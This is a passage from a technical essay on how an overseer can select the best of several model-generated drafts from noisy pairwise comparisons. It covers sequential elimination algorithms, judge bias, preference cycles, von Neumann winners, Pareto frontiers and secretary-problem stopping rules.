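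Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, point out that each round of a bracket has half as many pairs as the one before, so the overseer can repeat each comparison more times in later rounds. Their algorithm, KNOCKOUT, does this, and it allows all the pairs in a round to be judged at the same time. But all the drafts must be available before a bracket begins. A reviewer who orders drafts one at a time, and decides after each one whether to order another, needs a chain that stays reliable when judgments are noisy.

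### One champion, and a strict test for replacing it

In *Optimal Sequential Maximization One Interview is Enough!*, Falahatgar, Orlitsky and Pichapati (2020) designed such a chain, starting from SEQ-ELIMINATE, an algorithm they had helped develop in 2017. SEQ-ELIMINATE makes the first candidate champion, then compares each challenger with the current champion the same large number of times. The challenger becomes champion if its win rate is convincingly above one half. Otherwise the champion stays, and in either case the loser is permanently eliminated.

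Each of these series needs a very low error rate. With 100 challengers and a 1% chance of error in each series, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. SEQ-ELIMINATE therefore divides the total permitted risk, δ, by the number of candidates, n. This makes every series longer and requires the overseer to know n before she begins.

The improvement in the 2020 algorithms comes from recognizing that wrongly replacing the champion does more damage than wrongly rejecting a challenger. A wrongful rejection hurts the overseer only if the challenger was substantially better than the champion, and the proof requires avoiding this error only for the best candidate. A wrongful replacement loses the best draft she had and leaves all later challengers facing a weaker opponent, and every challenger is another chance to make this mistake. The probability of a wrongful replacement must therefore be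 very low for each challenger, while the probability of a wrongful rejection can stay at a fixed, moderate level.

Falahatgar and colleagues first work this out for a job interview in which each candidate answers questions one by one, and the employer sees only whether each answer is right. Candidate i has to score clearly above the champion's estimated score. The employer checks the running score at a series of checkpoints and ends the interview if it is too low at any of them. A candidate who passes them all replaces the champion. The permitted risk of wrongly rejecting the best candidate is δ/4. The permitted risk of wrongly promoting candidate i is δ/(16i²), which for the tenth candidate is 400 times smaller.

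The process can go on indefinitely because δ/(16i²) shrinks with the square of i. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total risk of a wrongful promotion stays below about δ/10 however many candidates appear, and the employer no longer needs to know n.

The version for pairwise comparisons works the same way. The reviewer compares each challenger with her champion a set number of times and checks whether its win rate looks closer to 50% or to 50% plus some tolerance ε. If it looks like 50% or less, she rejects the challenger. If it looks higher, she runs another round with a lower permitted risk of error, which takes more comparisons, and then possibly another. The challenger becomes champion only if it passes every round. Most challengers are worse than a good champion and fail in the first round, so she rarely has to run the longer ones.

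A small version of this idea helps even with eight drafts. Suppose the reviewer rejects a challenger as soon as it falls one vote behind, but makes it champion only when it gets three votes ahead. If the judge is right 75% of the time, a worse challenger takes over only 2.5% of the time. A better challenger fails 32.5% of the time, but most of those rejections do little harm. The table compares this rule with symmetric rules, under which voting on a pair continues until either draft has the required lead.

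| Procedure for eight drafts | Average comparisons | Chance of choosing the best | Expected quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one comparison per challenger | 7 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Bracket, one comparison per pair | 7 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Chain, out at 1 behind, champion at 3 ahead | 16 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Chain, lead of 2 either way | 22 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Bracket, lead of 2 either way | 22 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
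| Chain, lead of 3 either way | 39 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Bracket, lead of 3 either way | 39 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The lopsided rule chooses the best draft as often as a chain with a lead of two, ends with a better draft on average, and takes 16 comparisons instead of 22. The bracket still does better than the symmetric chain for the same number of comparisons, so a reviewer who already has all eight drafts should probably use the bracket.

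### What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

Falahatgar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final champion is an *ε-maximum*, meaning that it wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against any other candidate. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, the champion may be a draft that loses to the best one in up to 55% of comparisons. Because of this tolerance, the overseer doesn't have to make thousands of comparisons between two drafts that are practically tied.

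The proof assumes *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that the candidates have a true order and that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this assumption but is more restrictive, since it fixes the last figure at about 78%. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe strong stochastic transitivity as the wider class and note that Bradley–Terry and similar models often fit real comparison data poorly.

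Strong stochastic transitivity lets the overseer forget rejected candidates. Suppose the old champion was at least as good as a draft she rejected. If the new champion is better than the old one, the assumption guarantees that it would do at least as well against that draft as the old champion did, so she never has to compare the two.

Real judgments can violate this without anything odd going on. Let draft C contain a misspelled name and let draft B be the same letter with the name corrected. Almost everyone prefers B to C, say 95%. Draft A is a quite different letter, and 60% of colleagues prefer it to B. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 95% of them to prefer A to C. More likely the figure is 60-something, because the choice between two different letters depends mainly on taste and not on one misspelling. (Preferences that run in a circle violate the assumption even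 more directly.)

The 2020 algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to (n/ε²) log(1/δ), compared with (n/ε²) log(n/δ) for SEQ-ELIMINATE. No algorithm can improve on the 2020 algorithm by more than a constant factor, even if it is given n and can return to earlier candidates. For 10,000 candidates and a 10% risk, the logarithms are 2.3 and 11.5, so the 2020 algorithm could need about a fifth as many comparisons. For eight drafts at the same risk, they are 2.3 and 4.4, and the constants omitted from these formulas could easily cancel the difference.

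The constants are large. To tell a win rate of 50% or less from one of at least 50% plus ε, with risk δ, the paper's basic comparison routine uses

(2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

comparisons. At a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% risk, one pair takes about 2,950. At a tolerance of 0.2 it takes about 185. Applied to eight drafts with a total risk of 5%, SEQ-ELIMINATE would need about 32,300 comparisons at the finer tolerance and about 2,000 at the coarser one, where the chosen draft may lose to the best one 70% of the time. Halving the tolerance multiplies the cost by four. Greater certainty is much cheaper, since cutting the risk for one pair from 5% to 1% adds only 44%.

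These figures are the price of a proof that covers the worst case, and they overstate what the reviewer needs. By the usual normal approximation, about 1,080 comparisons are enough to distinguish 50% from 55% with a 5% risk of error each way, and a test of Wald's type would take a little over 500 on average. The bracket shows how misleading the general formulas can be. KNOCKOUT's cost grows more slowly with n than SEQ-ELIMINATE's, but for eight drafts at a tolerance of 0.2 its permitted maximum comes to about 14,000 comparisons, seven times as many. (It usually stops well short of that, because it drops a pair once the winner is clear.)

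Falahatgar and colleagues also simulated their algorithm with up to 10,000 candidates, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 10% risk, averaging each result over 100 runs. It used far fewer comparisons than SEQ-ELIMINATE when all candidates were equally good, and still used fewer when the better candidate in every pair won 60% of the time. A simpler modification of SEQ-ELIMINATE, which also works without knowing n but lacks the early rejections, used more comparisons than either. The researchers conclude that their algorithm outperforms even methods that may call candidates back, but they didn't run those methods and rely instead on earlier experiments in which SEQ-ELIMINATE beat them. All of the simulations satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and none involves a real judge or a set of candidates as small as a reviewer's eight drafts.

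The algorithm also doesn't determine when the overseer should stop drawing new drafts. It helps prevent a worse draft from replacing the champion for as long as new candidates keep coming, but she still has to decide whether another draft is worth the effort. That effort is now greater because judging each new draft takes several comparisons instead of one.

### Choosing which pair to compare next

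If the overseer already has all her candidates, she can use every earlier verdict to choose the next pair, instead of just comparing the current winner with the next candidate in line. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out the best way to do this when the aim is to find the top k candidates exactly and the allowed risk of error is very small. They assume each candidate has a hidden quality, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

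The algorithm relies on the fact that any wrong choice of the top k must reverse the order of at least one pair made up of a draft that belongs in the top k and one that doesn't. If the overseer wants only the best of eight drafts, there are seven such pairs, since the best draft can be paired with each of the others. Comparisons should go where they do most to rule out the reversal that is currently hardest to exclude. Often that means comparing the two leaders, but a comparison with a third draft can also help, because it gives indirect evidence of how good each leader is. After every verdict, the algorithm estimates the quality of every draft again and adjusts its plan. It stops when every reversal would explain the verdicts much worse than the current estimate does.

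As the permitted risk approaches zero, the average number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum, including constants. In simulations at a more ordinary risk of 1%, the new algorithm beat earlier ones when candidates' qualities were scattered at random over a fixed range. But when qualities were equally spaced and there were many candidates, its stopping rule was too cautious, and some older algorithms could finish sooner. Every algorithm found the right set in every run, which suggests that they all made more comparisons than a 1% risk requires.

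Two other papers from 2026 drop strong stochastic transitivity. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) assume only that there is a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate that wins at least half the time against each of the others. They show that comparing two losing candidates can then be worthwhile. Under strong stochastic transitivity, no draft beats a weak draft more often than the best draft does, so it makes sense to compare every draft with a good champion. Without that assumption, a middling draft may beat a weak one nearly every time while the Condorcet winner beats the weak one only narrowly. Comparing the weak draft with the middling one is then the quickest way to eliminate it, but the overseer first has to use comparisons to find such a pair.

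*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) presents another method for finding a Condorcet winner, with a stopping time that depends on the verdicts. The method also assumes that a quantity called the global gap is greater than zero. This gap is different from the winner's smallest margin over a rival. An overseer who can give a lower bound on the global gap in advance needs fewer comparisons.

Methods that continue until they reach a set level of confidence are poorly suited to a person with half an hour. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, say that such methods tend to need far more evaluations than a panel of people can provide. Their own approach fixes the number of evaluations in advance and lets evaluators either rate one item thumbs-up or thumbs-down or compare two. Early on, a random pair may well consist of two poor drafts, and knowing which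 is worse is useless. A few quick ratings can set such drafts aside, and comparisons can then separate the good ones.

They also explain why a comparison should not be judged by whether it alone could change the current choice. If the champion is two votes ahead, one more vote cannot overturn it, so a rule that looks only one step ahead gives that vote no value, even though several votes together might reverse the result. Their own rule chooses comparisons that reduce uncertainty about candidates near the cutoff, and switches to the one-step rule only when the budget has nearly run out. It beat the few existing alternatives in simulation. This result is more relevant to an overseer with a small budget than any of the guarantees, although the rule has no comparable guarantee about how often the final choice will be right.

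### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

All of these calculations count a repeated verdict as new evidence. This is reasonable in the interview setting, because each comparison sets the two candidates a new task. It would also be reasonable for an overseer who compares two AI models on a new prompt each time. But when she compares two finished texts, the texts stay the same each time. If she overlooks a wrong figure once, she will probably overlook it again, and she may repeat her earlier verdict from memory.

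In the extreme case, the judge is wrong about 25% of pairs and gives the same answer about a pair every time. A reviewer who waits for a lead of three gets it after three identical verdicts and believes her risk of error is 3.6%, when it is still 25%. A more typical judge might name the better draft 90% of the time on four pairs out of five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth, where the worse draft has some feature that misleads it. A single verdict from this judge is right 74% of the time, and the majority of a thousand verdicts on the same pair is right 80% of the time. Repetition removes only the random part of the error. The reviewer can't detect the problem from the verdicts alone, because a unanimous result may mean either a clear case or a consistent mistake.

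Braverman and colleagues give a simple argument for why no procedure can avoid this limit. An algorithm that never repeats a comparison cannot reliably find the exact median of a list, even if it compares every pair, because its one comparison of the median with its neighbour may be wrong. The same applies to finding the best draft. Suppose a judge is wrong about any given pair with probability 0.25, independently of the other pairs, and always gives the same answer for the same pair. Every other draft is as likely to lose to the best draft as to the second best, so only the direct comparison can show which of these two is better. No procedure that relies on this judge can therefore choose the best draft more than 75% of the time, however many drafts and comparisons it uses.

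Comparing more pairs and ranking candidates by their total wins can still reduce the damage, because one unlucky verdict no longer eliminates a good draft. Shah and Wainwright analyse this method. It doesn't depend on strong stochastic transitivity, and up to a constant factor no method is better at recovering the top candidates from randomly chosen comparisons. With eight drafts and one verdict on each of the 28 pairs, the best draft wins 5.25 comparisons on average and the second best wins 4.75. These two will often finish in the wrong order, but a really poor draft is unlikely to come first.

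Counting wins works only if errors on different pairs are unrelated. A judge that prefers long letters will favour the longest draft in all seven of its comparisons, and the total will reflect length as well as quality. Many model judges also favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Swapping the order exposes this bias, because the verdict changes even though the texts are the same.

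For errors that survive such checks, the reviewer needs a different judge or a different question. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With five judges, it is right 90% of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 75% of the time, so a second model trained on much the same data may add less than a colleague from another department. A more specific question can help just as much. A reviewer who asks "Which letter is better?" may choose a draft for its fluency ten times in a row, but if she asks which letter states the amount in the charity's accounts, she has to check the accounts.

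## What "best" means when preferences form cycles or criteria conflict

So far there has always been a best draft for the overseer to find, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose three colleagues help the charity's reviewer choose among drafts A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each colleague is consistent, but if they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Voting again won't change this, because nobody has made a mistake.

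A reviewer working alone can produce a cycle if she judges accuracy, clarity and warmth separately and prefers whichever draft is better on two of the three. Model judges produce cycles too, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which the model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent on its own.

### How the order of arrival picks the winner

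Suppose the reviewer runs the usual chain, with the three colleagues voting on each comparison. If A and B come first, A wins and then loses to C. If A and C come first, C wins and then loses to B. If B and C come first, B wins and then loses to A. The draft compared last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner, even though every vote is honest.

Legislatures use the same procedure to vote on amendments. The option that is first in the order wins only if it beats every other option, as *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) points out.

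With four drafts, the chain can even choose one that everyone ranks below another. Suppose the three colleagues rank them ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, from best to worst. All three prefer C to D. If the drafts arrive in the order C, B, A, D, then B beats C, A beats B, and D beats A. The reviewer sends D, which was never compared with C because C lost the first comparison.

The *top cycle* is the set of drafts that can win under some order. When every pair has a clear winner, *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) defines it as the drafts that can reach every other draft through a sequence of wins. D belongs to it because D beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. Shuffling the drafts stops anyone from using the order to choose the winner, but D still wins one time in twelve.

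### Christiano's answer: treat the comparison as a game

In his Arbital post *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano suggests treating the overseer's comparison as the payoff in a game. Two players each pick a draft without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose draft the overseer prefers wins a point from the other. If one draft beats all the rest, both players should pick it. If the preferences form a cycle, an opponent who knows your pick can always beat it, so you should choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

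The *minimax equilibrium* is a set of probabilities that lets a player at least break even on average against any opponent. Christiano proposes choosing the output at random with these probabilities. For the three colleagues' cycle, that means sending A, B or C with probability 1/3 each.

The probabilities change when some wins are more decisive than others. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, gives an example that we can restate for three drafts. X always beats Y, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in six. The margin of each win, meaning the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, is therefore 1 for X over Y, 1/3 for Y over Z, and 2/3 for Z over X. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of sending each draft. The mixture has to break even against each of the three:

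- against X: (2/3)z − y = 0
- against Y: x − (1/3)z = 0
- against Z: (1/3)y − (2/3)x = 0

So y = 2x and z = 3x, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the reviewer should send X with probability 1/6, Y with probability 1/3 and Z with probability 1/2.

Y gets twice the probability of X, even though X wins 58% of the time against a rival picked at random from the other two drafts and Y wins only 33%. Y is in the mixture because it is the only draft that beats Z.

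Christiano defends such choices by arguing that no option "reliably outperforms" one in the equilibrium's *support*, the set of options it picks with positive probability. X beats Y every time, but Y does better than X against Z, winning 67% of the time instead of 17%. The same holds for any draft in the support, because each one breaks even against the mixture. A rival that did at least as well against everything in the mixture, and better against something in it, would beat the mixture on average, which no draft can do in an equilibrium. The equilibrium also never picks D in the four-draft example, because C does at least as well as D against every draft.

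Even with this guarantee, the reviewer will send Y a third of the time, and any colleague who then sees X beside it will say that she sent the wrong letter. Like any rule based only on comparisons, the equilibrium can't show whether a draft is good enough or how much better it is than another. Christiano thinks the equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible if we have only comparisons, though he grants that this doesn't make it sensible.

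### The von Neumann winner and its rivals

Social choice theorists call the same idea a maximal lottery, and Brandt traces it to work by Kreweras in 1965. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to machine learning as the *von Neumann winner*. The paper studies systems that learn from duels, such as a search engine that shows a user results from two rankings and observes which the user prefers. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. Dudík and colleagues point out that a Condorcet winner may not exist, but that a von Neumann winner always does, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner.

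Randomizing makes more sense for a search engine than for the charity. A search engine handles many queries, so it benefits from a randomized choice that wins at least half its duels against any rival. The reviewer sends one letter, and she may find it hard to explain to her director why she chose it by lot.

She could instead choose the draft with the most pairwise wins. This rule is easy to explain, usually needs no lottery, always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and limits the damage from a single wrong verdict. But it can't settle a three-way cycle, because every draft has one win. It is also sensitive to duplicates, as Dudík and colleagues note. Language models often repeat themselves, and if the model produces draft B twice, A has two wins, one over each copy, while C and each copy of B have only one. A then becomes the sole winner. The equilibrium still gives A and C 1/3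 each and divides B's third between the copies.

Or the reviewer could ask whoever gave the verdicts to resolve the inconsistency. This should usually come first, since many cycles are just errors. If a judge is right about each pair 75% of the time, three drafts with a definite order will still produce a cycle 19% of the time. Repeating the closest comparison, or asking why C beat A, may resolve the cycle. This is harder after a reward model has been trained on the verdicts, because someone would have to withdraw the old verdicts and retrain it.

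Repeating the comparisons can't remove a cycle caused by lasting disagreement, like that of the three colleagues. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the lottery as a record of such disagreement, since it spreads its probability over the competing responses. That is a good reason to use it when training a model, which produces varied outputs anyway. Swamy (2024) introduced a training method along these lines that learns directly from comparisons through self-play, without first fitting a reward model. For a single letter, the reviewer might do better to ask her colleagues which criterion matters most.

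### What the equilibrium requires of a sequential overseer

An overseer who keeps only a champion can't compute the equilibrium. She needs the stored drafts, a comparison for each pair, and a way to draw at random. Eight drafts require 28 comparisons, or several times as many if she wants to estimate the margins. Adding a ninth draft requires eight more comparisons instead of one, and it may change all the probabilities.

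Running the chain longer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reviewer stores the four drafts from the earlier example and keeps comparing the champion with one picked at random. In the long run, the champion is A 20% of the time, B 40%, C 30% and D 10%, whereas the equilibrium gives 1/3 each to A, B and C and nothing to D. Laslier and Laslier (2013) explain in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* that a chain of this kind keeps visiting the whole top cycle, which is usually very large.

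They also studied a process that learns from its own results. It starts with an urn containing one ball for each draft, then repeatedly draws two balls, compares the drafts, and adds a ball for the winner. Drafts outside the equilibrium gradually die out, but the proportions of the others may never settle. When A's balls become common, C starts to win because it beats A, then B starts to win because it beats C, and so on. If the process instead draws three balls, compares the first two drafts, and then compares the winner with the third, the proportions converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. Christiano says that training on comparisons leads to the equilibrium if it converges, but the two-ball process shows that learning from comparisons doesn't always converge.

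Brandt describes another process that works, but his simulation takes 300,000 rounds for only three options. With a handful of drafts, comparing every pair and solving the equations is far easier.

Most of the time the reviewer won't need to do even that. After running the chain on eight drafts, she can compare the champion with the drafts it hasn't met (at most six). If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner, and she has used at most 13 comparisons instead of 28. If it loses to any of them, there is a cycle.

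### When one draft is more accurate and another is clearer

Cycles can arise when the reviewer combines several criteria into one verdict. She can avoid them by judging each criterion separately. One draft *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If draft A is more accurate and draft B is clearer, neither dominates the other. Domination therefore gives only a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no winner. But it can't form a cycle as long as her judgments on each criterion are consistent.

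The drafts that no other draft dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. With ten drafts and two unrelated criteria, it contains 2.9 drafts on average. With three unrelated criteria, it contains 5.1 on average, so domination rules out only about half of the ten drafts.

If she can keep her champion, she can easily find a draft on the frontier by replacing the champion only when a challenger dominates it. No rejected draft can dominate the final champion, because it would then also have dominated the champion it lost to. The order still matters, but this time it favours early drafts, because a first draft that is on the frontier is never replaced.

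The problem is harder without recall. Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, study the secretary problem with several criteria. A known number n of candidates are drawn independently from one distribution, and the employer succeeds if the one he accepts is on the Pareto frontier of all n. With one criterion, his chance of success approaches the familiar 37% if he sees only ranks, and 58% if he sees values from a known distribution. With two or more independent criteria, it approaches 100%. If M is the expected number of candidates on the frontier, the best possible chance of failure is approximately

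2 / (M ln M).

The same formula holds whether the employer sees exact values or only how candidates rank on each criterion. So when n is large, an overseer who can only compare outputs does almost as well as one who sees exact values, which is not true in the problem with one criterion.

A simple rule succeeds with probability approaching 1 as the number of candidates grows: the chooser passes over an initial share of them, then accepts the next one that no earlier candidate dominates. Unlike in the ordinary secretary problem, the share passed over must approach 100%. Waiting this long works because new undominated candidates keep appearing, and a late one has few successors that could dominate it.

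The best rule also depends on how likely a new candidate is to dominate the current one. Using ranks alone, the employer can estimate this from the first half of the candidates, all of whom he rejects. Suppose 5% of them were more accurate than the current candidate and 10% were clearer. If the criteria are independent, a new candidate dominates the current one with probability about 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. With a hundred candidates left, the chance that none dominates it is about 61%. The employer accepts an undominated candidate if the probability that a new candidate dominates it is below a threshold, which rises as fewer candidates remain.

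These results describe very long sequences. For two independent criteria, the formula gives a 13% chance of failure with a thousand candidates and 5% with a million. With ten, it gives 64%, which can't be right, because the employer could ignore clarity, apply the ordinary secretary rule to accuracy, and fail at most 60% of the time. (The most accurate candidate is always on the frontier.)

Correlated criteria make the problem harder. Accuracy and clarity may go together, since a muddled draft is often also wrong. If the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the frontier is eventually only about 40% as large as with independent criteria. The success rate still approaches 100%, but more slowly. Cristi and colleagues also construct a case where it never rises much above 58%. Its candidates fall into tiers, with each candidate dominating all those in lower tiers, and the highest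 occupied tier usually contains just one candidate. The researchers used ChatGPT and Codex to help develop their proofs and have published a formal version that a computer can check.

Because the charity stores its drafts, it doesn't need most of this. The reviewer's harder question is which draft on the frontier to send. Cristi and colleagues count them all as equally good, including a letter that is perfectly accurate but almost unreadable. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) extends the von Neumann winner to several criteria, each of which may have its own cycles, but the result is again a mixture of outputs. It is simpler for the reviewer to set a minimum standard for accuracy, using a reference output that just meets it, and choose the clearest draft that passes. If her judgments of clarity are consistent, this gives a single winner, which an ordinary champion procedure can find.

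## Candidates from sources of different quality

So far, every draft has come from a single source. Suppose the charity now pays for two models, a small one and a large one whose drafts are usually better. The reviewer has to decide which model to ask for the next draft, and a win over a draft from the small model should count for less than a win over one from the large model. We return to exact comparisons and a single order of quality, so all the uncertainty comes from the drafts.

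### Strength as a number of hidden drafts

The simplest way to describe the better source is to treat each of its drafts as the best of several drafts from the weaker one. If a large-model draft is like the best of three small-model drafts, it has strength 3 and a small-model draft has strength 1. He and Borovkov (2019), in *Limit theorems for record indicators in threshold $F^\alpha$-schemes*, credit this model to Nevzorov and allow the strength to be any positive number a. If F(x) is the chance that a small-model draft is no better than x, the chance for a draft of strength a is F(x) to the power a.

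We can picture a large-model draft as the best of three hidden small-model drafts. When the reviewer compares it with a single small-model draft, each of the four underlying drafts is equally likely to be the best, so the large model wins 3/4 of the time. In general, a model of strength a beats a model of strength b with probability a/(a + b). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but here the randomness comes from the drafts rather than the judge. The reviewer can use the formula to estimate strengths. For example, a model that wins three quarters of its comparisons with another is three times as strong.

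By the same reasoning, the probability that a new draft beats all the earlier ones is its strength divided by the total strength of all drafts so far, including its own. If two small-model drafts come first and a large-model draft third, the third is the best so far with probability 3/5.

For an overseer with recall, only the running total S matters. Her champion is the best of S hidden drafts, so its expected quantile, measured against the small model's output, is S/(S + 1). A win over a large-model draft counts as much as three wins over small-model drafts. Given S, the champion's own source doesn't matter. A small-model champion that has beaten four large-model drafts is as good, on average, as a large-model champion that has beaten three large-model drafts and one small-model draft, since S is 13 in both cases.

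Suppose a small-model draft costs 0.01, as before, and a large-model draft costs 0.02. Nine small-model drafts gave a net value of 0.81. Four large-model drafts have a total strength of 12, so their champion has an expected quantile of 12/13, or 0.923, and a net value of 0.843. The large model is the better buy here because each of its drafts has three times the strength of a small-model draft at twice the cost. At a price of 0.04, each would cost four times as much as a small-model draft, and the large model would be the worse buy.

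### Stopping without recall when strengths differ

The ordinary secretary rule is no longer right when candidates are unequal. The mathematician F. Thomas Bruss published a more general method in 2000, and *A sharp lower bound for choosing the maximum of an independent sequence* (Allaart and Islas, 2015) states it in full. It applies to a series of independent events, each with a known probability of success, and the aim is to stop at the last success. In our problem, a draft is a success if it beats every draft before it, so the last success is the best draft.

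If a draft is a success with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). The reviewer adds up the odds from the last draft backwards until the sum reaches 1. She passes over every draft before the one where the adding stopped, then takes the first success from that draft onwards.

She wins with this rule if exactly one success occurs from the starting point onwards. Write Q for the probability that all the drafts from that point on are failures, and R for the sum of their odds of success. Her chance of winning is Q × R. If she starts one draft earlier, and that draft is a success with probability p, her chance changes by Q × p × (1 − R). Starting earlier therefore raises her chance if R is below 1 and lowers it if R is above 1.

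In the strength model, a draft's odds are its strength divided by the total strength before it. Let a with a subscript be the strength of a draft and S with a subscript the running total. If she passes over the first k of n drafts, her chance of getting the best one is

P(k) = (Sₖ/Sₙ) × [aₖ₊₁/Sₖ + aₖ₊₂/Sₖ₊₁ + … + aₙ/Sₙ₋₁].

When every strength is 1, this is the formula for the ordinary secretary problem.

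Suppose the reviewer sees ten drafts, five from the small model and then five from the large one. Their total strength is 20. Counting back from the tenth draft, the odds are 3/17, 3/14, 3/11 and 3/8. The first three add up to 0.663 and all four to 1.038, so she should pass over six drafts and be ready to accept one from the seventh on. The first six have a total strength of 8, so she succeeds with probability 8/20 × 1.038, or 0.415. If she followed the ordinary rule and passed over three, her chance would be 0.333.

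If the large model's drafts come first instead, the odds for the last five drafts are small. Counting back from the last draft, they rise from 1/19 to 1/15, and the next three are 3/12, 3/9 and 3/6. The running sum is 0.880 at the fourth draft and 1.380 at the third, so she should pass over only the first two drafts. Her chance of success is then 6/20 × 1.380, or 0.414, compared with 0.396 if she passes over three.

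In both cases she passes over about 37% of the total strength, rather than of the drafts. This is 8 units out of 20 in the first case and 6 in the second. One very strong candidate can change the rule. If nine small-model bids precede a bid of strength 9 or more, the last bid's odds are at least 1 and she should wait for it. Even with unequal strengths, her chance of success never falls below 1/e. Bruss showed in 2003 that this is the lower limit whenever the odds add up to at least 1, which they always do here because the first draft is certain to be the best so far.

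The method does require the successes to be independent, and in the strength model they are. In the first example, the sixth draft beats the first five exactly when the best of the first eight hidden drafts is one of the last three of those eight. Knowing whether this happened leaves the order of the first five hidden drafts just as random, so it doesn't change the chance that, say, the fourth draft was a success.

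Other mixtures of sources can break this independence. In an example from Allaart and Islas, the first candidate has value 1, the second has value 0 or 3 with equal probability, and the third has value 0, 2 or 4, each with probability 1/3. The third is the best so far with probability 2/3 if the second has value 0, but only 1/3 if the second has value 3. The odds algorithm would use the average, 1/2, in both cases. *New developments of the odds theorem* (2012) covers extensions to some kinds of dependent events and to people who may make more than one choice. For long sequences, He and Borovkov prove that sources need to fit the strength model only at the top of the quality range, above a level that the champion eventually and permanently exceeds, because poor drafts rarely become champions.

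### When later drafts tend to be better

A reviewer who improves her instructions after each draft should expect the later drafts to be better. Pinsky (2021), in *The Secretary Problem with Biased Arrival Order via a Mallows Distribution*, solved the secretary problem for candidates that tend to improve in this way. Each possible arrival order has a probability proportional to q^n, where n is the number of pairs in which the better candidate arrives first. If q is 1, all orders are equally likely. The further q falls below 1, the more the better candidates tend to arrive late. The later of two consecutive drafts is better with probability 1/(1 + q), which is 53% for q = 0.9 and 67% for q = 0.5.

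For a fixed q and a long sequence, the employer should reject all but the last q/(1 − q) candidates, rounded up to a whole number, then take the first who beats everyone before. With a thousand candidates and q = 0.9, he should reject the first 991, and he gets the best about 39% of the time. With q = 0.5 or less, he should wait for the last candidate, who is the best with probability 1 − q.

Pinsky also lets q move closer to 1 as the sequence grows, as 1 − c/n for n candidates. The limiting chance of success is then 1/e, just as it is without drift, but the share to pass over becomes

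(1/c) × ln(1 + (eᶜ − 1)/e).

For a hundred candidates and q = 0.99, c is 1 and the share is 49% instead of 37%. The later of two neighbours is then better only 50.3% of the time, which nobody would notice by comparing neighbours. With q = 0.95, the share is 80%. For moderate drift, between these cases and a fixed q, the limit is still 1/e but the cut-off moves almost to the end.

This is the strength model in another form. If each draft is 1/q times as strong as the one before, the odds algorithm gives exactly Pinsky's formula for the chance of success. With ten drafts and q = 0.8, so that each draft is 1.25 times as strong as the one before, the reviewer should pass over the first six. She then succeeds with probability 0.421, compared with 0.293 if she passes over three. If strengths fell at the same rate instead, she should pass over only the first draft, or the first two, which is practically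 as good.

For overseers with recall, the record of wins and losses was no help in deciding when to stop, but that assumed a source that doesn't change. If the source drifts, the record can help. In the earlier example, a colleague's nine drafts each beat the one before. Without drift this happens once in 362,880 times, and with q = 0.8 about once in 11,400 times, so the streak is about 32 times as likely with drift. If she doesn't know whether her new instructions are helping, the streak is some evidence that they are. If her drafts do drift at that rate, the tenth beats the ninth with probability 0.22 instead of 0.10.

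### When drafts from different groups are hard to compare

The reviewer can easily compare two short emails or two formal letters. To choose between an email and a letter, she may have to ask the director what the donor would prefer. Benomar, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) study this situation as a secretary problem in *Addressing Bias in Online Selection with Limited Budget of Comparisons*. Candidates belong to K groups that are equally good on average. Comparisons within a group are unlimited, while each comparison across groups uses one unit of a budget B.

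The simplest algorithm works as follows:

1. Pass over a fixed share α of the candidates.
2. After that, ignore any candidate who isn't the best so far in its own group.
3. If a candidate is the best in its group and some budget remains, pay one unit to learn whether it is also the best so far overall. Accept it if it is, and reject it otherwise.
4. If the budget has run out, accept the next candidate who is the best in its group.

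(In this version, one payment settles whether the candidate beats the best of all the other groups. If each payment covers only one pair of candidates, the algorithm needs K − 1 extra units to find the best of those it passed over.)

As the number of candidates grows, the chance of success for two groups approaches

α² × Σ [1/α − (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵇ/b!)],

where L is ln(1/α) and the sum runs over b from 0 to B. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for three groups, with the ordinary cut-off of 1/e.

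| Paid comparisons | Success with two groups | Success with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.159 |
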